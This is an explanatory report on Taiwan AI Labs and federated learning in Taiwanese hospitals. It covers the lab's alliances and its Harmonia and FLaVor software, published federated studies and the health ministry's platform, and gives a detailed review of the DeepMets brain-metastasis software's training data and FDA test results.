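# Taiwan AI Labs: Federated Learning and Medical AI in Taiwanese Hospitals

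## The lab and how federated learning works

Taiwan AI Labs is a non-profit research organisation in Taipei, founded in 2017 by the computer scientist Ethan Tu. Tu had created PTT, Taiwan's largest online bulletin board, and had spent 11 years at Microsoft, according to *講者介紹*, a speaker biography from the public broadcaster PTS. The lab works on medical AI, speech recognition, smart cities and the tracking of online disinformation. In medicine it promotes federated learning, which means training one model across several institutions that keep their own data and exchange only model updates. Accounts of who paid for the lab differ. Taiwan Today's *Plans for Taiwan AI Labs unveiled* (2017), a government news report, described a "privately funded" organisation with the chip designer MediaTek among its backers. Two years later a trade magazine profile, APAC CIOOutlook's *Taiwan AI Labs*, credited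 the launch to the Ministry of Science and Technology. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng mentioned both government and private financing in *Andrew Visits Taiwan AI Labs*, and this is probably the best short description. The lab has close ties to government. Tu has sat on official advisory committees, and in December 2026 he told the Peruvian newspaper La Razón, in *Taiwán fabrica el 100 % de los chips avanzados*, that a former science minister is among the lab's directors and that President Lai supports its plans for a federated AI alliance. Tu's statement is the only evidence here for the president's support.

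The lab's imaging software reaches the market through a company called Taiwan Medical Imaging (TAIMedImg). In 2019 that was the name of a product suite, which APAC CIOOutlook described as the lab's flagship. By 2025 it was also a company in Kaohsiung with US clearance for DeepMets, a program that outlines tumours that have spread to the brain. A later news item in the same magazine calls the company a subsidiary. Taiwan AI Labs' website calls it a "strategic partner", as it does Yating Intelligence, a firm that develops AI for businesses. The clearance file from the FDA (2025), the US regulator of medical devices, lists a contact address for the company at ailabs.tw, the lab's domain. The two clearly work together day to day, but none of these documents states who owns the company's shares, so they support little more than calling it an affiliate.

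### Why hospitals do not simply pool their records

A model that reads brain scans generally improves with more scans from more places. The obvious way to get them is centralised training, which means copying every hospital's data to one site and training the model there. Hospitals have good reasons to hesitate. A hospital that hands over a copy is still responsible to its patients for what happens to it, and cannot reliably get it back. One break-in at the central site exposes the patients of every hospital. Deleting names does not always protect patients, because an outsider can sometimes identify them by matching the remaining details against another dataset. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) gives this as a reason to avoid holding even "anonymized" data centrally.

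A hospital could instead train a model on its own records and share it with the others, but the model may be less accurate there. A model learns whatever predicts the right answer in its training data, including patterns specific to that hospital, such as its make of scanner, its mix of patients and how its doctors label images. At other hospitals, those patterns may be missing or mean something different.

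DeepMets is a mild example of how a model's performance can vary between scanners. In a test on 158 American scans, it wrongly marked an average of 0.354 spots per scan as tumours. The average was 0.537 on Philips scanners and 0.509 on scanners with a 3-tesla magnet. The FDA file also shows that it found a larger share of the real tumours in these two groups (about 95% and 94%, against 90% overall), so it seems to have marked spots more readily on those machines rather than simply performing worse. Some of the gap may be chance, since the groups are small. Still, a hospital would want to know about this sort of shift before installing a model from somewhere else.

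### One round of federated averaging

Federated learning is an attempt to train on many hospitals' cases without the copying. McMahan and colleagues, who worked at Google, coined the term and proposed a method called federated averaging. They had phones in mind, but the steps carry over to hospitals:

1. A server sends the current model to each hospital. The model is a long list of numbers, called weights. In the first round these are usually random, but every hospital receives the same ones.
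2. Each hospital trains the model on its own cases. It runs a small batch of scans through the model, measures the error, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and moves on to the next batch. It may go through all its cases several times.
3. Each hospital sends its changed weights back. This is the model update. The scans stay where they are.
4. The server averages the returned weights, counting hospitals with more cases more heavily. The result is the model that it sends out in the next round.

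With phones, the server picks a random fraction of the devices each time. A handful of hospitals can all take part in every round. The averaging step is one line of arithmetic:

w = Σ (n_k/n) w_k

Here w is the new shared value of a weight, and w_k is the value that hospital k sent back after its local training. Hospital k has n_k cases and all the hospitals together have n, so n_k/n is hospital k's share of the cases. The sign Σ means "add this up over all the hospitals".

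Suppose three hospitals have 1,000, 600 and 400 cases, and follow a single weight through one round.

| Hospital | Cases (n_k) | Share (n_k/n) | Weight after local training (w_k) | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B | 600 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| C | 400 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Together | 2,000 | 1.0 | | **0.36** |

The server sets the weight to 0.36 and sends it to all three hospitals, which start the next round from that value. A plain average, counting each hospital equally, would have been 0.30. Hospital A has half the cases, so its value counts for half of the weighted average. If A's local value rose by 0.10, the shared value would rise by 0.05, whereas the same change at C would add only 0.02. Without A, the shared value would have been 0.22. The server repeats this calculation for every weight in the model, and even a small digit-recognition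 network in the Google experiments had 1,663,370 weights.

The average is weighted by cases rather than hospitals because the aim is a model with the lowest average error over all 2,000 cases, as if they were in one place. If each hospital computes a single training step over all of its cases, the weighted average is exactly the step that centralised training would have taken on the pooled data. Federated averaging gives up this exact match by letting each hospital take many steps before reporting back, which reduces communication. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with a method that averages after every step.

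Every hospital has to start each round from the same model because two neural networks can do the same job with differently arranged weights, and averaging those weights may produce a network that doesn't work. The Google team tested this by training two digit-reading networks on separate sets of 600 images. The average performed badly when the networks began from different random weights, but when they began from the same weights, it had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone.

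### When the hospitals differ

Federated learning matches pooled training exactly when each hospital takes a single step, however different the hospitals are. With many local steps, each model drifts towards what suits its own hospital's cases, so the differences between hospitals start to affect the result.

Differences between scanners can make the shared weight wrong for some hospitals. Suppose the weight in the example controls how strongly the model reacts to a bright rim around a tumour. Hospital A's scanner shows such rims faintly, so training there raises the weight to 0.50. C's scanner shows them brightly, so 0.10 is enough. The shared value of 0.36 is then too low for A and much too high for C, where the model may label harmless bright spots as tumours. Further rounds may not fix this, since training at A keeps raising the weight and training at C keeps lowering it. A large model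 can partly compensate, because its other weights can learn to recognise the type of scanner and adjust for it. The main attraction of training across hospitals is that a model trained on images from both scanners has at least a chance of working with both.

Patients also differ between hospitals. A referral centre may see mostly advanced cancer, while a district hospital sees mostly normal scans. The shared model's estimate of how common tumours are will lean towards the rate at the hospital with the most cases, even if that hospital is unlike those that will use the model.

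Labelling seems to me the nastiest of these problems, because

 the disagreement is not in the patients at all. If doctors at A draw the outline of a tumour around its swollen edge and doctors at C draw it around the core, the average blends two conventions and matches neither. In centralised training somebody can open the images side by side and notice. In federated learning the server sees only weights. The phone setting largely avoided this difficulty, since the next word that a person types is itself the correct answer, whereas a tumour outline needs a doctor to draw it.

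It is unclear how uniform Taiwanese medical records are. APAC CIOOutlook reported in July 2019 that the island's single public insurer had led every medical institution to standardise its records. That December, Tu told Digitimes that government, researchers and industry were still working towards uniform formats for medical data. Both may be true, because two radiologists can still draw different outlines on the same scan even when insurance claims are standardised.

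McMahan and colleagues found that federated averaging coped well with uneven data, but they tested it on handwritten digits, small photographs and text, so each hospital project needs its own evidence of how well the method handles uneven data. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, advises projects to record how sites differ in data volume, labels and population, to report the shared model's results for each participant, and to compare them with those from local and centralised training. The results for each participant matter most in a case like the one above, where the overall score could be high even if the model failed at C, which has only a fifth of the cases.

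### Training a model, testing it and running it

In federated learning, hospitals train a model on their own records, and their updates change the shared weights. Hospitals can also keep their records on site while using a finished model, but the model then learns nothing from those records. A hospital can run such a model on its own patients like any other software, and no patient data has to leave. Several hospitals can also test a finished model on their own cases and send back only the scores. CERN's *Federated Evaluation* describes tools for this kind of testing at research institutes.

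The fact that twenty hospitals use a product doesn't show that their patients' data helped train it. Testing a model at twenty hospitals gives better evidence of its accuracy than federated training without such a test, but it doesn't fix a model that fails. Federated training also carries a privacy risk, because the updates hospitals send out can leak information about patients. A hospital that only runs a finished model on site need not send anything out.

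Tu uses the word "federated" loosely. In the December 2026 interview, Tu said that the lab takes AI modules to hospitals and gives the answer there, without storing private information on servers, and that "we call this development federative artificial intelligence" (in translation). As La Razón reports it, this means running a model at the hospital. The same article lists federated learning among the lab's specialities, so Tu may well have been simplifying for journalists. But readers cannot conclude from the label alone that several hospitals trained a given model together. The health ministry (MOHW) also has its own platform on which hospitals propose joint training projects and look for partners, so not every federated project in Taiwan belongs to the lab.

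### The lab's published software

The lab has put two federated learning packages on the code-sharing site GitHub, under the account name ailabstw. According to the introductory page of ailabstw's *Harmonia*, each participant runs two containers, which are sealed packages of software that behave the same on any machine. The Operator container tracks the training's progress. The Application container holds the hospital's own training code or, on the coordinating side, the code that combines the updates. Training plans, shared models and local models are stored in git repositories, which record every change to a file. When a new version arrives in a repository, the next stage of training starts automatically.

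The first release of Harmonia also included a module for differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change a result. The project looks small because a copy of the repository page from ailabstw shows only six recorded changes, but the team may have developed the software elsewhere and published it in a few large pieces.

The newer package is AILabs' *FLaVor*, short for Federated Learning and Validation Framework. It starts a hospital's existing training program as a separate process, so the program can be in another language or depend on conflicting software. Developers need to add only a few signals and file exchanges to the program. FLaVor covers both training and testing, with separate documentation for each. Version 2.0.0, which AILabs dated to July 2024, added a service for running finished models. A hospital that uses FLaVor may therefore be training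 models, testing them or running finished ones.

Neither introductory page names the rule the server uses to combine updates. In Harmonia, the code in the Application container sets that rule, and outsiders are invited to contribute new methods. The two pages do not confirm that the rule is federated averaging, the natural guess, or document what the lab uses in its hospital projects today. GovTech says a project should record the aggregation strategy for every training run. Without it, an outsider cannot tell whether a hospital with 400 cases gets a fifth of the weight, a third, or some other share.

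## The hospital alliances and what they have produced

Taiwan AI Labs has launched at least three federated learning alliances since about 2020. They have similar names, and news reports sometimes credit one with another's work.

The earliest alliance is for medicine. OpenGov Asia, a news site about government technology, reported that a Taipei "research organisation", evidently the lab, had launched it a year earlier to develop AI for health care with the National Health Insurance (NHI) Administration, National Taiwan University Hospital, Taipei Veterans General Hospital and other medical centres. Early results included software that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays and for brain tumours on MRI scans. It is unclear whether several hospitals trained either of these together. The NHI Administration also has a central archive, which held 2.2 billion medical images by the insurance scheme's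 25th anniversary. Researchers working with industry have been able to apply to use it since June 2019, so a model from an alliance hospital may have been trained centrally.

On 29 January 2021 the lab launched the Taiwan AI Federated Learning Alliance, with Tu as president. The alliance covers transport, manufacturing, art and finance as well as medicine. AI Taiwan's *“Taiwan AI Federated Learning Alliance” encourages AI advancement while protecting privacy rights*, the lab's launch statement on a government website, describes plans for companies to choose a problem together, train a model and bring it to market. It also mentions policy proposals and the training of specialists, but it names no member companies or hospital projects.

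The Kaohsiung alliance has a clearer membership: the lab and four medical centres in the city, namely Kaohsiung Medical University Hospital, Kaohsiung Chang Gung, Kaohsiung Veterans General and E-Da. The city government supports it. The alliance probably dates from July 2023, when Focus Taiwan's *Kaohsiung aiming to transform healthcare with generative AI* (2023) reported that a research centre and some of the city's major hospitals were setting up an AI healthcare cluster. Tu has called the alliance the first of its kind in the world, which seems inconsistent with the lab's own medical alliance, formed about three years earlier.

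### The 161 models and FedGPT

In a speech in Kaohsiung on 21 March 2025, Tu gave the most specific account of what the alliances have produced. *打造可信任的聯邦式AI平台 讓智慧醫療從高雄走向世界* (2025), an article on 元氣網, the United Daily News health site, reports Tu as saying that the national medical alliance had built 161 federated models across hospitals, in specialties including orthopaedics, cardiology and nephrology. Their uses ranged from diagnosis and image reading to drug development, voice-filled forms and the automation of hospital routines. Tu added that daily use in real medical settings had verified the results. The newspaper's health division co-hosted the event, so the article is a friendly report of the speech and not an independent check of Tu's claims.

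A week later, *AI智慧醫療大未來 高雄打造輸出基地* (2025), on the same site, gave the figure of 161 models straight after describing the Kaohsiung alliance, as if the four hospitals there had built them. The earlier article follows the speech more closely and names the national alliance, so it is more likely to be right. Building 161 models would be a much more intensive programme for four hospitals than for medical centres all over Taiwan.

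It is also unclear what Tu counts as a model, since ten versions of a chest X-ray program could be one model or ten. Some of the listed uses, such as voice-filled forms, do not obviously need training on several hospitals' patients, and Tu has used the word "federated" for software that merely runs inside a hospital. No known peer-reviewed paper identifies its model as one of the 161. For most of them, the public cannot tell which hospitals took part, how many records they used, or whether the shared model did better than one hospital could have done alone. Tu may well be counting projects on the lab's platform honestly, but the count is not evidence of the models' accuracy.

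In the same speech, Tu presented FedGPT, a plan for language models that hospitals would train, test and run on their own premises. Tu argued that general chatbots learn from too much non-medical text to be useful in clinics, and that a hospital needs an assistant that understands surgery, scans and medical records. Tu compared FedGPT, which would keep learning and updating itself, to a trained employee who works for only one employer and leaks nothing.

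That comparison doesn't fit the name well, because a model that learns from one hospital and is shared with nobody is not federated. Tu may have meant that hospitals first train a common model together and then each adapt a private copy. That would be a sensible design, but it is not explicit in the report of the speech. *Training a Deep Contextualized Language Model for International Classification of Diseases* describes a small Taiwanese precedent for the joint step, a model trained across Far Eastern Memorial Hospital, National Taiwan University Hospital and Taipei Veterans General Hospital. The model read discharge notes and assigned diagnosis codes from the fixed, standard list that hospitals use in their records, which is a much narrower job than acting as a clinical assistant.

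### Published studies from Taiwanese hospitals

Some of the lab's partner hospitals have published federated studies with other organisations. The best documented is *Federated machine learning for predicting acute kidney injury in critically ill patients* (Huang and colleagues, 2023), which predicts this sudden loss of kidney function in intensive care patients 24 hours ahead. The researchers started with a model trained only at Taichung Veterans General Hospital, on 13,861 admissions. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who develops the condition than to a random patient who does not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

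The Taichung model scored 0.911 at home and less everywhere else:

| Hospital | Cases | AUROC of the Taichung model |
|---|---|---|
| Mackay Memorial | 12,483 | 0.865 |
| National Cheng Kung University | 10,768 | 0.825 |
| Kaohsiung Medical University | 12,299 | 0.812 |
| Taipei Veterans General | 2,874 | 0.760 |

The Taipei hospital had the fewest cases and by far the highest rate of kidney injury, about 67% compared with 31% in Taichung. Federated learning is supposed to ease the problem of such differences between hospitals' patients.

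The five hospitals then trained a neural network together for 30 rounds on records from 2018 and 2019, and the team tested it on patients from 2020. Its AUROC was 0.012 to 0.039 higher than the Taichung model's at the other four hospitals. In Taichung it was 0.003 higher, which could easily be chance.

The gains are real, but the comparison favours federated learning because the shared model was trained on data from all five hospitals, while the Taichung model was trained on none from the other four. Mackay Memorial might have done just as well by training a model on its own 12,000 or so cases. The main comparison includes neither that kind of local model nor one trained on pooled records, so it cannot show whether federated training matches centralised training. At the time of publication, the team was applying to the Taiwan Food and Drug Administration (TFDA) for approval of the original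 Taichung model, not the federated one.

Taiwan AI Labs is not among the authors' institutions or the acknowledged funders. The funding came from the science ministry and the Taiwan Smart Healthcare Alliance, which is a state programme and not one of the lab's alliances. The National Science and Technology Council ran it from 2021 to 2023 to promote federated learning and testing across hospitals, according to the council's call for proposals, *113年度國家科學及技術委員會 智慧醫療系統跨院驗證計畫 徵案說明*. Since 2024 it has concentrated on testing models that already work in at least one hospital. The council's plan for 2026, *第二期「臺灣智慧醫療聯盟(TSHA)」115年度智慧醫療系統跨院驗證計畫*, calls for test sites in Europe, starting with Sweden and the Netherlands, and places the programme's office at Taichung Veterans General Hospital.

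The COVID-19 work also came from elsewhere. Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Using machine learning methods to investigate the impact of comorbidities*, predicted death within 30 days among 4,081 patients at three branches of National Taiwan University Hospital. A model trained at the Taipei branch, the largest of the three, scored an AUROC of 0.96 there but did worse at the Hsinchu and Yunlin branches. Federated training improved the scores at those two branches but lowered the Taipei score to 0.90, so a hospital in Taipei's position might reasonably prefer to keep its own model.

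The 0.96 is open to doubt, however. Of the 2,156 Taipei patients, 141 (6.5%) died. The researchers reported that the model flagged 94% of the patients who died and 20% of those who survived. Among 1,000 such patients, it would flag about 61 who died and 187 who survived, so roughly a quarter of the flagged patients would have died. The reported share was 57%, which would require a death rate of around 22% in the test group. Because real deaths were rare, the team had added artificial records of patients who died to the training data. If some of those records also got into the test data, the 0.96 is too high, and part of the drop to 0.90 may not be due to federated learning.

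That study lists authors from National Taiwan University Hospital, American institutions and Taiwan's health ministry, but none from the lab. National Taiwan University also took part in an international federated model that predicts how much oxygen COVID-19 patients will need. The National Health Insurance Administration links this model to research by the chip company NVIDIA and does not mention the lab.

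### Do federated models match centralised ones?

The Taiwanese studies leave this question open, so the answer has to come from research elsewhere. In an early and much-cited study, *Federated learning in medicine*, Sheller, Edwards and colleagues (2020) trained models to outline brain tumours on MRI scans from ten institutions. They measured quality by the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the total size of the two outlines. A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no overlap. The federated models reached 99% of the quality of centralised ones.

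The 99% is slightly flattering, because even a poor model gets a fair Dice score. It is more informative to ask how much of the benefit of pooling survives. Sheller and colleagues also tested the models on scans from two centres outside the group:

| Training method | Dice, Washington University | Dice, MD Anderson |
|---|---|---|
| One institution alone (average of ten) | 0.666 | 0.705 |
| Federated | 0.771 | 0.820 |
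| Centralised | 0.782 | 0.828 |

At Washington University, centralised training improved on the average single institution by 0.116 and federated training by 0.105, about 91% as much. At MD Anderson, federated training achieved about 93% of the centralised improvement. Federated training needed 2.26 times as many passes through the data. These are good results, but the researchers got them by splitting an existing public collection back into its ten sources. Someone had already gathered and labelled the scans, so the experiment avoided much of the trouble that working hospitals have with incompatible files and differing labels.

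*Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models to local and centralized* (Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 160 studies published up to March 2024, with 8,149 comparisons between models. It covered federated learning and some related methods that also leave data in place. Centralised models did better than decentralised ones in 78% of comparisons on accuracy and Dice score, but the two were about even on AUROC, with centralised models ahead in 51%. Decentralised models did better than models trained at a single site in 83% of comparisons on accuracy and 86% on precision, the share of a model's positive findings that are correct.

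The split between AUROC and accuracy makes sense because AUROC depends only on whether the model ranks sicker patients above healthier ones, while accuracy also depends on the threshold used to separate them. A single threshold may suit some hospitals badly if their patients and scanners differ, and doctors using a diagnostic product generally rely on that threshold. For software that outlines tumours, the relevant measure is Dice, on which centralised training has a fairly consistent advantage.

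The accuracy gap between federated and centralised models is often small. Where both scored at least 0.80, which Diniz and colleagues considered good enough for clinical use, the typical gap was 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. But in up to 18% of comparisons, only the centralised model reached 0.80. A hospital group choosing federated learning should therefore expect to lose a little accuracy in most projects and to have an occasional project fail when it would have succeeded with pooled data.

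Later studies fit this pattern. *Development and validation of random-forest based federated ensemble learning algorithms* (2026) used records of 29,479 patients from eleven Austrian hospitals to predict delirium. A model trained on the pooled data had an AUROC of 0.855, higher than every alternative, including federated models that averaged the predictions of the hospitals' models instead of their weights. Single-hospital models ranged from 0.633 to 0.829. *Exploring the limits of localization* (2026) studied kidney injury in a national network of hospitals that perform surgery. Its federated model did better than local ones at the great majority of hospitals. Hospitals with the fewest cases gained the most, and each additional hospital improved the results less than the one before.

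This last finding is somewhat inconvenient for the lab's alliances, because their known hospital members are mostly large medical centres, which have enough patients to train decent models alone. Small district hospitals probably have more to gain from joining.

### The health ministry's platform

The health ministry is building its own federated network, and this one is meant to reach smaller hospitals. It grew out of a programme for testing medical AI. The Ministry of Health and Welfare's *Accelerating the Commercialization of Smart Healthcare Products in Taiwan* explains that many models learn from a few hundred or a few thousand cases and then lose accuracy in ordinary clinics. From mid-2024 the ministry funded five hospitals to set up centres where developers can test a model on patients outside its training data before applying for a TFDA licence. When the system formally opened in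 July 2025, the Taipei Times named four subsidised hospitals: Taichung Veterans General, Kaohsiung Chang Gung, Tri-Service General and Far Eastern Memorial.

The ministry recommends that the centres use federated learning for scans and laboratory results, which look much alike from one hospital to the next, and centralised testing for clinical notes and other varied records. If a model fails, the centre can give its developer de-identified patient data to improve it, so some data still reaches developers. This help is useful, but a second test means little unless it uses different patients.

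In September 2025 the ministry signed an agreement with Mahidol University in Thailand. Developers in either country can pay to have their models tested in the other, the Taipei Times reported. The partners also plan to train models together for reading mammograms, finding tuberculosis on chest X-rays and grading prostate cancer in tissue samples. The Ministry of Health and Welfare says each side is developing its own base models before the joint federated training starts, so it is too early to look for results.

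In January 2026 the ministry announced an International High-Computing and Federated Learning Center. According to the Taipei Times, health minister Shih Chung-liang said that 16 major hospitals had taken part in a proof of concept, and that the ministry hoped to extend the system to 100 regional hospitals and eventually to every hospital in Taiwan. He gave no accuracy figures, and a proof of concept can show that the hospitals' computers work together without showing that the resulting models work well.

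The Ministry of Health and Welfare's platform does not appear to use Taiwan AI Labs' software. The ministry checks that each hospital has enough computing power for the "NVFLARE workloads" it will receive. HIT Consultant (2024) describes NVFlare as an open-source federated learning framework from NVIDIA. The ministry's account of the platform mentions neither Taiwan AI Labs nor its packages, Harmonia and FLaVor. The lab could still have a role that the ministry does not describe, and the two networks share at least one hospital, Kaohsiung Chang Gung. But there is not enough evidence to count the ministry's 16 hospitals as users of the lab's technology.

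The ministry's money has reached few hospitals so far. At the March 2025 event where Tu spoke, Wang Chao-yuan, the superintendent of Kaohsiung Medical University Hospital, said that hospitals propose and pay for most medical AI work themselves, without a stable public budget, 元氣網 reported. Wang wanted the law to provide incentives and subsidies. Wang's hospital belongs to the lab's Kaohsiung alliance but is not one of the four test centres that the ministry subsidises. The ministry's platform does offer participants other returns. Depending on the project, hospitals can co-own a model and earn revenue in proportion to the data they contribute, co-author the research, or be paid for labelling data and testing models. Except for the payments, these returns depend on a project producing something worth selling or publishing, and the hospital has to find the staff and computers first.

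## DeepMets and the other imaging products: data, tests and approvals

DeepMets, the best-documented of the lab's medical products, finds and outlines brain metastases on scans. Doctors often treat these tumours with radiosurgery, in which a machine such as the Gamma Knife aims many thin beams of radiation at a tumour from different directions. Before treatment, somebody has to find each tumour on the patient's scans and draw its edge so that the planning software can target the dose. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified assessment of an FDA-cleared deep learning algorithm for automated detection*, note that the drawing can be slow and that doctors often disagree about the edges, especially of small tumours.

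DeepMets drafts these outlines. The hospital gives it an MRI scan taken after an injection of contrast dye, which makes metastases easier to see. A neural network marks the tumours, and a second component converts the outlines into a standard file that radiotherapy planning systems can open. DeepMets has no viewer or editing tools, so the clinician opens the file in other software, corrects or confirms each outline, and then plans the treatment.

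The US clearance limits the software to adults whose metastases doctors have already diagnosed from a scan, and to tumours at least 10 mm across. According to the FDA file, it is not for patients who have had open brain surgery or have other kinds of brain tumour, or for scans with too much movement. A trained professional must thoroughly review every outline before treatment.

### Outlining known tumours and detecting new ones

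Press accounts make more ambitious claims for DeepMets. Philstar (2024), a Philippine news site, credited it with detecting tumours at an early stage and reducing waiting times. Manongdo made a similar claim in *Artificial Intelligence Can Help Doctors Spot Brain Tumor in Minutes*, a report for the University of the Philippines Manila on a forum held there in December 2024, and said a result takes five minutes.

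The journalists' references to detection match what Hsin Mei Wu, the head of radiology at Taipei Veterans General Hospital, told the forum. Wu said the software was originally meant to help radiologists find metastases during Gamma Knife treatment, because missing one tiny lesion can have consequences, and that outpatients normally wait at least seven days for a result. The hospital may well use DeepMets to find metastases, and the software's Taiwanese licence may allow this.

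The US clearance for DeepMets does not cover finding tumours in people without a diagnosis. The test behind it could not have supported that use, because every patient in it had metastases, whereas most people in a screening programme would have none. If DeepMets marked healthy brains as often as it made false marks in the test, scanning 1,000 healthy people would produce about 350 false marks. The test also did not examine whether the software can distinguish a metastasis from another kind of tumour. A draft that takes five minutes shortens the wait for outpatients only if a doctor is free to check it.

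The 10 mm limit also excludes most of the tiny lesions that worry Wu. Wang and colleagues studied 435 metastases in 100 patients who had radiosurgery at Stanford University. Half of the tumours were smaller than 0.112 cubic centimetres, the volume of a sphere about 6 mm across. About three quarters were smaller than 10 mm, so at a centre like Stanford the US clearance would cover only about a quarter of the tumours that doctors need to outline. It may cover a larger share elsewhere, because Stanford treats unusually small metastases.

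### Where the training data came from

Taiwan Medical Imaging trained DeepMets in two stages, according to the summary it submitted to the FDA. The first stage used scans of 1,029 patients who had Gamma Knife treatment at one major Taiwanese medical centre between 1993 and 2017. The company then tuned the model on data from 559 patients in a nationwide healthcare database, covering 2018 and 2019.

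The summary does not name the medical centre, but it is very likely Taipei Veterans General, which developed DeepMets with the lab. It was the first medical centre in Taiwan to introduce the Gamma Knife, according to National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University (NYCU, 2024). A data sheet on the university's website, *腦部MRI (腦轉移瘤)*, describes a similar collection from the same hospital: 1,000 cases from 1999 to 2017, with about 135 images each and tumour outlines drawn by hand in the Gamma Knife's planning software. The two collections may overlap, but they differ in size and starting year, and nothing shows that they are the same. Old treatment records like these appeal to developers because they include expert outlines, which are otherwise expensive to produce.

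The company's summary doesn't mention federated learning, though a summary of this kind may leave out how the training was organised. The data it describes suggest that the company probably didn't use it. The first stage used one hospital's patients, so there were no other hospitals to exchange model updates with. The second used a database, probably the NHI archive, that already combined records from across the country. The company could in theory have kept the two datasets in separate places and exchanged only model updates between them, but there is no evidence that it did.

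Manongdo reported that Kai Wei Yu, a radiologist at Taipei Veterans General, gave a different account at the forum in Manila, where he said six large hospitals in Taipei had contributed to the initial data collection. Some of their scans may have reached DeepMets through the national database, or Yu may have been describing another version of the software. His account could be partly explained by a government project that began in 2017, when the science ministry started building collections of medical images, including brain metastases, with Taipei Veterans General, National Taiwan University and Taipei Medical University. But Lin, Hsiao and Fan (2020) wrote in *Transformation of the Taiwan Biobank 3.0* that only those three institutions could share the data at that time, so the project does not account for all six hospitals.

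For the version sold in the United States, the company's statement to a regulator deserves more weight than a news report of a talk. Even if Yu was right, the six hospitals may have sent copies of their scans to one place. Neither account shows that hospitals trained DeepMets together while keeping their scans on site.

Tu told the forum that patient information was safe because DeepMets analyses uploaded images through federated learning. As in the La Razón interview, Tu seems to have been describing the use of a finished model.

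### The American test

The best evidence of how well DeepMets works is a test that Taiwan Medical Imaging ran on scans from the United States. It used one scan from each of 158 patients, and the scans contained 289 tumours measuring at least 10 mm. They came from 16 imaging facilities and four manufacturers' machines, and none had been used to develop the software. Three experienced radiologists outlined the tumours under published clinical guidelines, and the company compared the software's outlines with theirs. The test was fairly demanding because the model was trained in Taiwan and tested on another country's patients and scanners.

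The company set a minimum standard for each of five measures. It based the first two on similar products that the FDA had cleared, and estimated the other three from published research and clinical needs.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 89.97% | 86.51 to 93.43% | above 80% |
| False positives per scan | 0.354 | 0.215 to 0.481 | below 0.5 |
| Dice score | 0.70 | 0.67 to 0.72 | at least 0.65 |
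| Hausdorff distance | 6.66 mm | 5.86 to 7.41 mm | at most 8.0 mm |
| Distance between centres | 1.75 mm | 1.33 to 2.11 mm | at most 2.0 mm |

DeepMets met all five standards on average. The 95% interval is roughly the range of true values that fit the results, given the limited number of patients tested. For the distance between centres, the interval extends slightly past the limit, so the true average could be a little worse than the company wanted.

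Sensitivity is the share of real tumours that the software finds. A false positive is a mark where the radiologists saw no tumour. The first two rows of the table imply that DeepMets found about 260 of the 289 tumours, missed about 29 and produced about 56 false positives, or about one in six of its marks. These counts could be slightly off if the company averaged each patient's results instead of counting all the tumours together. A doctor preparing treatment for ten such patients could expect to add about two missed tumours and delete three or four false marks.

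The other three measures describe the quality of the outlines. If the software's outline is the same size as the radiologists', a Dice score of 0.70 means that 30% of it lies outside theirs and that it misses 30% of the tumour. The Hausdorff distance is the gap between the two outlines where they are furthest apart. An average of 6.66 mm is large for a tumour that may be only 10 mm across, although one stray bulge in an outline can produce a gap that size. The centres of the two outlines are less than 2 mm apart on average, so DeepMets generally puts the tumour in the right place but draws its edge roughly. This is tolerable in a first draft, but it would be a serious problem if a doctor accepted the outlines unchanged.

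It is harder to judge whether these results are good for this type of software. In the Stanford study, a competing product called VBrain found all but one of about 108 tumours at least 10 mm across, a higher share than DeepMets's 260 out of 289, but its test was easier in some ways. The typical Stanford scan had slices 1 mm thick, while the DeepMets test accepted slices of up to 5 mm, and VBrain also used a CT scan of each patient. Some of the researchers worked for VBrain's manufacturer. VBrain made 0.72 false marks per patient, about twice as many as DeepMets, but its test also counted much smaller tumours.

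VBrain's Dice score of 0.723 and DeepMets's 0.70 may not be directly comparable. VBrain's score included only the tumours it found. It is unclear from the company's summary whether DeepMets's score counts a missed tumour as zero. If it does, DeepMets's average for the tumours it found would be about 0.78. A fair comparison would need both products to outline the same scans.

### Patients for whom the test is less reassuring

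Besides the patients scanned on Philips and 3-tesla machines, two groups had more than 0.5 false positives per scan, the company's limit for the test as a whole. The rate was 0.568 for patients older than 71 and 0.750 for patients with more than 15 tumours.

For patients over 71, DeepMets also found slightly more of the real tumours than average, about 92%, as on those scanners. For patients with more than 15 tumours, it did worse on both counts, finding only 80%. These patients' tumours take longest to outline by hand, so a good draft would save the most work. But the 158 patients had only 289 measurable tumours in total, so this group was probably tiny and its results could easily be due to chance.

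The result for 3-tesla machines may matter more in practice, because Wang and colleagues write that doctors should generally use thin-slice scans from these machines to outline tumours for radiosurgery. Hospitals that follow this advice should expect more false alarms than the headline figure. Taiwan Medical Imaging includes all four results in the instructions for users.

The test cannot show whether the software works equally well for patients of different races. The records listed 104 patients as White and one as African American, and gave no race for the other 53. Ethnicity was missing for 154 of the 158. The company said this information was missing because identifying details had been removed. No patient was recorded as Asian, but the training data came from Taiwan, so the lack of information about Black and Hispanic patients is probably the more serious gap.

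### What the US clearance means

The FDA received the application on 14 February 2025 and cleared DeepMets on 28 May, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. A 510(k) clearance is permission to sell a device that the FDA judges substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The predicate for DeepMets was VBrain. Both products use neural networks to outline brain tumours on the same type of MRI scan and require a clinician to finalise the outlines. VBrain also covers two other kinds of tumour, so the DeepMets application was for a narrower use.

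The summary compares the product with VBrain mainly by describing their uses, technology and test designs. The company did not run both products on the same patients. VBrain's own test had used 116 cases from four institutions.

Substantial equivalence does not show that patients do better when their doctors use the software. In the American test, DeepMets worked alone, and no doctor used its outlines to plan a treatment. The test therefore could not measure whether doctors worked faster, overlooked fewer tumours or had fewer patients whose cancer came back. According to the clearance, DeepMets is meant to speed up treatment planning, but the summary contains no measurement of time saved. Some doctors might also trust its outlines too much and miss tumours they would have found on their own.

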